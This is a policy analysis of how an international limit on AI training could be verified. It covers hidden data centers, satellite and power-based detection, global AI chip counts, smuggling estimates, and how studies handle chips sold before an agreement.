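The methods for verifying a ban are at very different stages of development. Governments could introduce whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work fairly easily, and Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He offers as a model the US financial regulator's whistleblower program, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements from several employees that their organization does no banned research would be just as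 easy to introduce, but useless against a competent cheat. Monitoring how chips are used still needs significant research. Software that checks a company's code and reports only violations could protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to confirm that it had checked all the code and that nobody had manipulated its results.

One of the more promising ideas for detecting a secret project relies on its need for chips. A project with a small hidden cluster might invent a better training method but lack the computing power to exploit it. If it turned to a large registered data center, inspectors reviewing the training code there could notice the unpublished method. This check fails if the project has enough hidden chips of its own.

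A ban could be useful even if some research continued. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If 10% remained and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.12 a year instead of 3, or by only 28% over three years. Progress probably wouldn't slow that much, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the progress, the yearly factor would be 1.44 and the compute needed would fall by two-thirds over three years, still far less than the 96% fall without a ban.

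These figures assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, and perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Tadepalli modeled AI improving itself in this way with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, but his model omits any shortage of compute for training and experiments, which a ban would create.

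Automation would also weaken the mechanisms that are ready now, because a copy of an AI system is harder to detect than a human expert and would not be available for interviews. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable enough model. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban and considers secret data centers the hardest part of the problem.

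## Finding undeclared data centers

The problem of secret data centers that Scher raises affects any limit on training, because checks on declared chips reveal nothing about chips elsewhere. Yet in a July 2026 survey of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten found that most of the attention goes to declared chips. They sorted the proposed measures into 34 categories, of which 15 keep known chips within the rules, 11 control newly made chips, and eight help to find hidden sites. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain none of the last eight. The count is rough because it lists "challenge inspections" under known chips, although inspectors could also use them to check a suspicious building. Still, the search for hidden sites gets the least attention, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first as the threshold falls.

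### What a data center looks like from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is the best outward sign of a data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute maps large sites, adds backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the evidence at three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide above this power | Other sites with similar cooling or power use |
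|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1,325–30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

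The range of 335 to 1,325 is a 2023 study's estimate, made with 70% confidence. According to the study, the estimate probably leaves out some company-owned and Chinese data centers. Nobody has counted the data centers above 1 MW, so the middle row gives only the limits set by the other two rows.

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of ground, and few buildings that small have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of large towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. The analyst still has to judge the number and size of the towers, because 3% of a million small buildings would be 30,000 buildings with at least one tower.

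A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same cooling equipment as many hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records could help because a data center's consumption stays nearly constant day and night, while that of most commercial buildings falls when people go home. But other industries, such as cryptocurrency mining, also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, so even a large constant load doesn't prove that a site is running AI. The Verifier would also need the electricity companies' cooperation, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could defeat this check at any scale.

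The feasibility studies find other sensors no more promising. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country and also show only the outside of a building. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little because chips in a training run exchange their results inside the data center. Instruments that detect vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

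Combining methods helps, but the Verifier has to choose between missing more hidden sites and visiting more buildings unnecessarily. Suppose a country has a million buildings of plausible size, and that satellite images and power records each reveal 80% of hidden sites, wrongly flag 1% of other buildings, and make their errors independently. If inspectors visit every building that either method flags, they have a 96% chance of finding a given hidden site, but they also visit almost 20,000 other buildings. If they visit only the buildings that both methods flag, the number of unnecessary visits drops to 100, but the chance of finding the site falls to 64%.

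Power is also becoming a weaker guide to computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continues for three years, 10 MW will run enough of the newest chips to match about 41,000 H100s instead of 10,000. If an agreement starts then, a hidden site could do about four times as much computing as one today without looking any larger from above.

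### Clymer's satellite classifier

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centers above 10 MW, mainly because of one piece of open research. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the 0.5 MW sites was a small university cluster.

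Four sites are so few that a classifier able to find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The result makes good performance at these sizes unlikely, but it does not show at what size the classifier starts to fail. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might work at 5 MW or stop working just below 10.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites it recognized, and a perfect score means little without that number. If it found 10 out of 10, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. That lower limit would rise to 86% with 20 out of 20 and 97% with 100 out of 100.

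Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms in a search of a whole country. Current mapping projects mostly avoid this problem because they begin with a clue. Epoch AI searches documents such as building permits for an address, then uses satellite images to follow the construction. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, and that the rules on publishing construction documents vary from place to place. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, so the low coverage is not evidence against satellites. But its successes don't show that satellites can find a site with no documents.

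Clymer's result also doesn't establish the limit of what intelligence agencies can find. They may have better images, intercepted messages and informants, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. However, the 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and a state that breaks an agreement would try very hard to hide it. Nobody has published a test of either effect, so the smallest site that a capable agency could detect in a hostile country might be well below or well above 10 MW.

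### What a hidden site could train

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that around a million chips have no known owner, which is too many to rule out a site of that size.

At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, or six times what Wasil and colleagues estimated for the most powerful systems of 2024. The other sizes scale in proportion:

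| Hidden H100s | FLOP in six months | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 289 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 289 days |

The two right-hand columns use the lowest and highest bans among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. If inspectors could rule out every hidden site with 10,000 H100s or more, no remaining site could exceed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would then be fairly safe, at least until algorithms improved, but bans at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ would not. If inspectors could rule out only sites with 100,000 or more, a smaller hidden site could break even the 10²⁷ FLOP ban within a year.

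Searching for undeclared data centers therefore supports some proposals better than others. Aguirre omits methods for finding hidden sites, but this matters less because his ban begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a violator would need a very large site to train at that scale. Al Ramiah and colleagues also omit them, but propose a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 hidden H100s could reach in a month.

### People and paperwork

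The case for optimism about finding undeclared data centers depends mostly on information from people. Scher and Thiergart include spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews in what they call human intelligence, and they give it one of their best ratings, "High; under a year". That rating describes how ready the method is, not how likely it is to succeed.

A large data center needs many people to build it and keep it running. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that no single sensor could rule out a hidden underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that construction and maintenance might well reveal it. They point to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions scale with the number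 of chips, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour and 10,000 would have one every five hours. Many common faults require a technician to clean or reconnect a cable, so a site of either size needs a permanent crew. A cluster of 100 H100s would be interrupted only about once every three weeks, and one trusted person might be able to maintain it.

Physical and human evidence are both strongest for large sites. A Verifier that uses informants as well as satellites is much more likely to find a site with 100,000 H100s, but may be only slightly more likely to find one with 100.

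Baker and colleagues note that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so the suppliers' public statements and confidential records could point to a hidden site. To find clusters hidden inside a known building, they suggest adopting the IAEA's practice of comparing a facility with its design documents, which would help show that it has no secret rooms.

Outsiders have already learned a lot from such records. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, identifies 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers. It finds projected capacity of more than 750 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, well above official targets. That is about 750,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*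 draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and concludes that the military is buying advanced American chips.

These builders and buyers were not hiding from an AI inspectorate, and a secret project would presumably publish much less. Chip smuggling is a better comparison because smugglers try to avoid detection. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, says that six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling into China, with estimates ranging from tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. The journalists had no power to inspect warehouses or demand documents, so their success is encouraging for a Verifier with an intelligence service. But the wide range of estimates shows that they did not learn the full extent of the smuggling.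 One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

An agreement's inspectors would have to learn where smuggled chips are soon enough to stop them from being used, not just know that smuggling happens.

### How quickly would anyone find a hidden site?

Koopmanschap and Barten grade methods by the size of the site, but neither they nor Baker and colleagues estimate the chance of finding a site within a given time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer in its work on Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together.

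The online discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate of an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and the United States responds competently. The middle estimate in the discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents "before accounting for detection". That is no more than 1.4% of the total only if the world has over 100 million H100-equivalents, so the estimate must refer to a future with far more chips than today.

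This is an estimate of how much a state could hide at the start, not of how long the chips would stay hidden. It is also rough, since the group reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

At 40% utilization, 1.5 million H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days. The group is still optimistic because Plan A has a different goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, explain that a covert project could not keep pace with the declared ones. The declared projects continue to advance under Plan A, but they would have to stop under a fixed limit on training, and a hidden project could then overtake them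 much sooner.

A simple model shows how much the missing estimate matters. If the Verifier has a 5% chance of finding a site each month, the formula for Shavit's random inspections, with months in place of inspections, gives a 26% chance after six months and 95% after five years. Although the five-year figure might be reassuring for an agreement meant to last for decades, a site with 10,000 H100s needs only about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Verifier would have a 5% chance of finding it in that time. In five years the site could complete about 60 such runs. To have a 90% chance of finding it within six months, the Verifier would need a monthly chance of 32%.

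In reality, the monthly chance of detection would change over time. It should be highest during construction, when land is being cleared and equipment delivered. Teague and colleagues expect that to be the best time to detect the kind of site they studied. If a site is already complete when the agreement begins, the Verifier has to rely on old evidence. Archived satellite images could help, since Epoch AI already uses them to reconstruct when a data center was built. People who worked on the site may also talk years later.

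Koopmanschap and Barten call the search for hidden sites the task that determines whether verification succeeds, but they don't conclude that most research should go into it, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks. Repeating Clymer's test with several hundred sites, including many between 1 and 20 MW, and publishing the false alarms along with the misses would be a relatively cheap next step. It would at least show how well satellites can find sites that nobody is trying to hide. Measuring the effect of concealment is harder, since a government would have to disguise some sites and let another team search for them.

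## How many AI chips already exist and how many are accounted for

A state can fill a hidden data center only with chips whose absence goes unnoticed, so such sites would be easier to find if somebody knew how many AI chips exist and who has them. The best public count, from Epoch AI, was 20.2 million chips at the end of 2025, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten in July 2026. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these chips to the companies that owned them and 15% of the total to identified facilities. The stock has grown a great deal since the end of 2025.

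### How Epoch AI makes its count

Chipmakers don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so estimates mostly start from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to divide its AI chip revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its price. In the first quarter of 2024, for example, $13.8 billion from H100s and the closely related H200s, at $25,000 each, gives about 550,000 chips. If the average price was $22,000, the same revenue gives about 625,000.

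The number of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, is estimated from the financial reports of Broadcom, which supplies them. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the weakest. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Amazon's large data centers provide a firm minimum, but anything above it depends on indirect evidence and a few analysts. Most of the 90% ranges for individual chip types and quarters span a factor of about two. The world total should be more accurate if the errors partly cancel out.

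The count leaves out smaller chipmakers and unsold stock, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. It also includes chips that are not running yet. Assuming installation takes three months, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The other four million were presumably in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings, where they would be harder for inspectors to count.

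### Chips or H100-equivalents?

Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million "chips", but their figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists about 3 million chips of models made for the Chinese market (Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips designed to comply with US export controls). Their combined computing power equals that of only 1.1 million H100s, which is close to the 1.12 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a similar figure from the New York Times, 1.16 million, and gives the unit as H100-equivalents.

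Chip counts and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse because the world totals are close in both units. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table adds up to 20.7 million chips, or 18.1 million H100-equivalents, though its data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete.

A Verifier would need to know which models of chip are missing as well as how many. An Nvidia H20, one of the models for China, counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, while a B200 counts as about 2.5. At 40% utilization, 100,000 missing H20s could perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, while 100,000 missing B200s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷, enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

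H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, which suits a limit set in FLOP. They are a poorer measure of how well chips run trained models, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures, covers all chips sold. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their combined capacity for running AI agents grew by an estimated factor of 4.6, while their combined peak speed grew by a factor of 2.6. The difference could matter for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation is inference.

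Epoch AI's table contains 12.6 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025. Growth of 2.6 times a year would bring the total to about 33 million by mid-2026. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues still put the total at about 20 million chips in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. At this rate of growth, the world gains about 86,000 H100-equivalents a day, so even a perfect count would soon be out of date. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

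### Who owns the chips

Chips can be unaccounted for because outsiders don't know who owns them, where they are or what they are used for. The best public figures are on ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total.

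| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | The exact number each company has |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 million | Which company has how many |
| All others | 3.36 million | How many belong to companies that could easily be identified |

The last two rows make up the 4.5 million that Epoch AI has not traced to a named owner. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. The Chinese group covers official purchases and Huawei's production, and most of its chips are probably in China. The "others" include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research labs. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centers in operation. At 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents,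 that is 850,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the "others" row.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder can be traced too. They estimate that about a million chips have no known owner but show no calculation. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered an error of that size in its own figures. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "others", which inflated both that row and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

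Public estimates can be imprecise even when the chips' owner is known. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so outsiders could not tell if Google had 100,000 H100-equivalents more than the central estimate. Google presumably knows how many it has. A Verifier would start with the uncertainty in the public count, but an inspector with access to Google's invoices and serial numbers could produce a much more accurate one.

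### Where the chips are and what they do

If 15% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents are in identified facilities, about 17 million are somewhere else. Epoch AI has looked only for the largest sites, so the owners of these chips are not necessarily hiding them. Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it, because American companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI now also keeps a database that estimates the geographic distribution of chips from customs and production data.

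Known sites can be a misleading sample. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China had 15% of the computing power in its data set of large clusters, almost three times China's share in the later ownership figures. The difference may be partly because the figures are from different dates, and partly because only some owners publish details of their clusters.

Even less is public about how the chips are used. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they depend on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's best guess is that these two and xAI together could use fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of computing use in September 2026, but *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five developers. A company's total also can't show whether a particular group of chips was used in a forbidden training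 run.

Another approach is to estimate how many chips a country needs for its known AI services. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried both methods for China. The supply-side count in its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is higher than Epoch AI's figure because it includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk also added up the chips needed for chatbots, video generation, surveillance, training and other uses, which came to at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which again gave a total of 2.8 million.

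The match depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of the chips are in use. The same method gives 5.6 million if 10% are in use and 1.9 million if 30% are. The author concedes that the two matching estimates may both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. If the 20% figure is roughly right, a state would have plenty of idle declared chips, which is a reason to monitor use as well as ownership.

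### How many chips have smugglers moved?

US export controls have banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have supplied some. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in Chinese hands.

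Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports about smuggled chips. The alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips were detected, which implies a total of 350,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It then adjusts downward because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, which gives a central estimate of 530,000.

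The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers sold 1,600 chips each, for example, the total would be 120,000. Epoch AI then adds an estimate for buyers who bypass the sellers. The total for both years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

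| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk extended CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from the same source. CNAS describes its result as an extrapolation from known cases.

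Official cases confirm much less. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. The prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages in the indictment suggest they believe most of the $2.5 billion worth did. The other case comes from Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 may or may not be in China. By contrast, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s handled by a company called Hao Global reached the country.

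Later evidence tends to support the estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data up to September 2026 are consistent with smugglers having moved over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. If those chips provided as much computing power per dollar as the chips in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 170,000 H100-equivalents, though the estimates may already include some of them.

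Reselling the hidden chips is legal within China, so the Chinese government could probably find out much more about them than American researchers can. Under an international agreement, it might then declare them or keep them for a secret project.

### How exact would a count have to be?

A count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents could be about 99.5% complete and still miss 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips perform 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest figure Epoch had published for a single model as of September 2025. It also finds that the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year. If that trend continued, a hidden run on those chips would have set a record in 2025 but would have been only a quarter of the size of the largest run a year later.

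The number of missing chips that an agreement can tolerate depends on its limit. The table compares the number of H100s that would reach each limit in one year, at 40% utilization, with the size of the whole stock:

| Limit (FLOP) | Missing H100s | Share of 20.2 million | Share of 33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.0004% | 0.0002% |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

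A violator who used 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, as Scher and colleagues assume, would need only 32 chips for the lowest limit and 32,000 for the highest.

Epoch AI's correction for Oracle was almost 13 times the tolerance for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Official records might reduce the error enough for that limit, especially if the Verifier only has to monitor one country. If Chinese companies have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled ones, the tolerance of 79,000 would be 4.4% of them. Records of legal sales could plausibly be that accurate, but estimates of smuggling are not, since the range in *Diversion and resale* alone is 1.3 million wide.

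For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the count would have to be accurate to about four chips in a million. No method described here is nearly that accurate, and more staff or better paperwork would probably not change that. A single order in the Chinese market can exceed that margin. One seller told the New York Times that companies bought 200 to 300 chips from him at a time. If they were H100s, 250 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months.

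To turn missing chips into a training cluster, somebody still has to bring them together, supply power and cooling, and connect them with fast networks. A cluster of 79,000 H100s needs a building that analysts have a good chance of finding in satellite images if nobody disguises it. If the same chips were instead scattered among 1,000 owners with 79 each, no owner would come anywhere near 10²⁷ FLOP unless they could train a model together over slow connections. Without that ability, the parties to an agreement with a 10²⁷ FLOP limit could ignore the loss. But under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, each owner could break the agreement within a year.

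How smugglers distribute their chips therefore matters as much as the total number. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers, many with only dozens of chips a month. Chips sold that way probably ended up in many small clusters. But in the Supermicro case, 141,000 H100-equivalents allegedly passed through a single company. If one buyer kept that many chips together and could power them, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months.

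## How the studies deal with chips sold before an agreement

If an agreement took effect today, roughly 33 million H100-equivalents would already be with their owners. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking these chips when they wrote their survey. Shavit's logging firmware and the chip features that Baker and colleagues want would be easiest to introduce in future chips, so each study has to address existing ones too. None of the six main studies claims to solve this problem.

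### What each study says about the existing stock

Shavit says old chips limit his design because governments may be unable to modify or even find them. He gives no figure for the smallest run his system could then detect, but we can estimate one with the conversion formula. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so 1,000 unmonitored H100s could carry out runs of up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year without his system detecting them.

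In their survey, Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centers. They too acknowledge that this works less well if a violator uses older chips, but they don't estimate how many such chips there are.

Harack and colleagues come closest to assuming that chips sold before an agreement won't be a problem. Their "Yes" on whether data center regulation could be verified after five years depends on equipment installed in declared data centers, and none of their four pessimistic assumptions is that many chips are missing. They rely partly on satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared chips, but write that such unilateral methods are of limited use for learning what another state computes and mainly show its activities in broad outline. These methods may be able to find a large building, but probably not a few thousand old chips.

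Chips sold before an agreement are a smaller problem for Baker and colleagues because they only look for undeclared collections controlled by a single entity, with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. Old chips scattered among hundreds of unconnected small owners don't matter in their framework, though they would matter under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart expect the first count of existing chips to be quite difficult, but think that political will, new laws and the small number of chipmakers could help governments locate "a significant fraction" of them. They set a higher standard for success, writing that governments can rule out secret, dangerous AI development if they can account for "nearly all" AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. Scher and Thiergart don't show how governments could get from a significant fraction to nearly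 all.

The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan. Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first, because they can exceed the training limit soonest. The table compares their schedule with the time each cluster would need to reach two of the draft's limits, under their assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Registered by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²³ FLOP |
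|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |

Except for the largest clusters, the authorities would register clusters of each size at about the time they could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP, or shortly before. This schedule is much too slow to enforce the draft's other ban, on adding more than 10²³ FLOP to a finished model. It also conflicts with the treaty text, which requires governments to find and gather all clusters above 16 H100s within 120 days.

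Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be registered quickly, since a few large data centers hold most of them. But they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. By that standard, the small clusters registered last still matter. The draft doesn't estimate how many chips would never be found.

### Checking a first declaration against sales records

Any remedy has to start with a baseline declaration, a party's first full report of the chips and data centers it holds. Under the MIRI draft, governments would report the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the threshold, and how the chips are connected. They would have to update this information at least every 90 days.

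The Verifier can compare the register with what manufacturers delivered:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips declared − chips proven destroyed

Suppose sales records show that a country received 2 million H100s. The chips' owners declare 1.95 million and can prove that they destroyed another 20,000. The remaining 30,000 could perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

A gap of 1.5% wouldn't prove that the government is cheating, because companies lose invoices, resell equipment and throw away broken chips. To keep governments from blaming a gap on discarded chips, the MIRI draft counts a broken chip as working until somebody certifies that it was destroyed under supervision. That rule can't help with chips scrapped before the agreement, because nobody certified their destruction.

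This check needs chip owners, chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to open several years of sales records. Foreign inspectors might examine only a sample, which would protect some trade secrets. Scher and colleagues think the records would cover even classified government projects, since those probably bought their chips through a traceable supplier at some point.

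The main weakness of sales records is that they identify who bought a chip, not who has it now. A smuggled chip usually has a valid invoice from its first sale. Records from a country's own chipmakers are also less convincing, because the government under inspection may be able to influence them.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's first nuclear declaration

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to give the IAEA an initial list of all its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium it had produced since the 1970s without full IAEA inspections.

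IAEA inspectors began checking the list in November 1991. They measured the declared material and used old operating records from the enrichment plants to work out how much enriched uranium the plants should have produced. The result didn't match the amount on the list at first, so the inspectors had to examine the plants' history in more detail.

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear bombs, and the inspectors extended their investigation to the weapons program. In September 1993, almost two years after the first inspections, the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the original list was incomplete.

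The case shows that old records can make a first declaration credible even when a country has kept a weapons program secret. The same approach exposed North Korea's false declaration. Inspectors of AI chips would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because chips, unlike uranium, have serial numbers.

In most other ways, South Africa was an easier case than the United States or China would be. It had already given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it, so it gave the inspectors unusually wide access. Its enriched uranium came from a few plants on a single site, whereas thousands of organizations own AI chips. A secret AI project could also do a lot of damage while inspectors were still reading the files. In two years, 10,000 undeclared H100s could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

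### Moving chips into monitored buildings

Once inspectors have located a group of chips, a government can move the chips to a site that the inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues consider this the only feasible option for existing chips at present, other than destroying them, because the chips' security features are too weak for remote monitoring.

One study's plan would require clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to be moved to monitored sites. The agreement's technical body would have to receive 14 days' notice of each transfer and approve it, and inspectors could watch the move. Gathering the chips could take longer than finding them, because the monitored sites may not have enough room. If a country's small owners had 100,000 H100s between them, a new site to hold them all would need about 100 megawatts of power.

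Governments could start before any agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering tax incentives to universities and start-ups that put their chips in large data centers, or giving them cheap access to shared computing so they don't need their own chips.

The plan needs a very large number of owners to cooperate, and some governments would have to compensate them. The US Constitution, for example, requires this when the government takes private property for public use. The plan's main weakness is that inspectors can only move chips they know about. The chips also remain on the territory of a government that might later expel the inspectors and use the chips. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger, but reply that other countries can more easily watch chips in a few known places and, if necessary, disable them.

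### Adding devices to old chips

Engineers could make chips sold before an agreement easier to monitor by fitting them with the sealed secure processors described in Scher and Thiergart's survey. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that only reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

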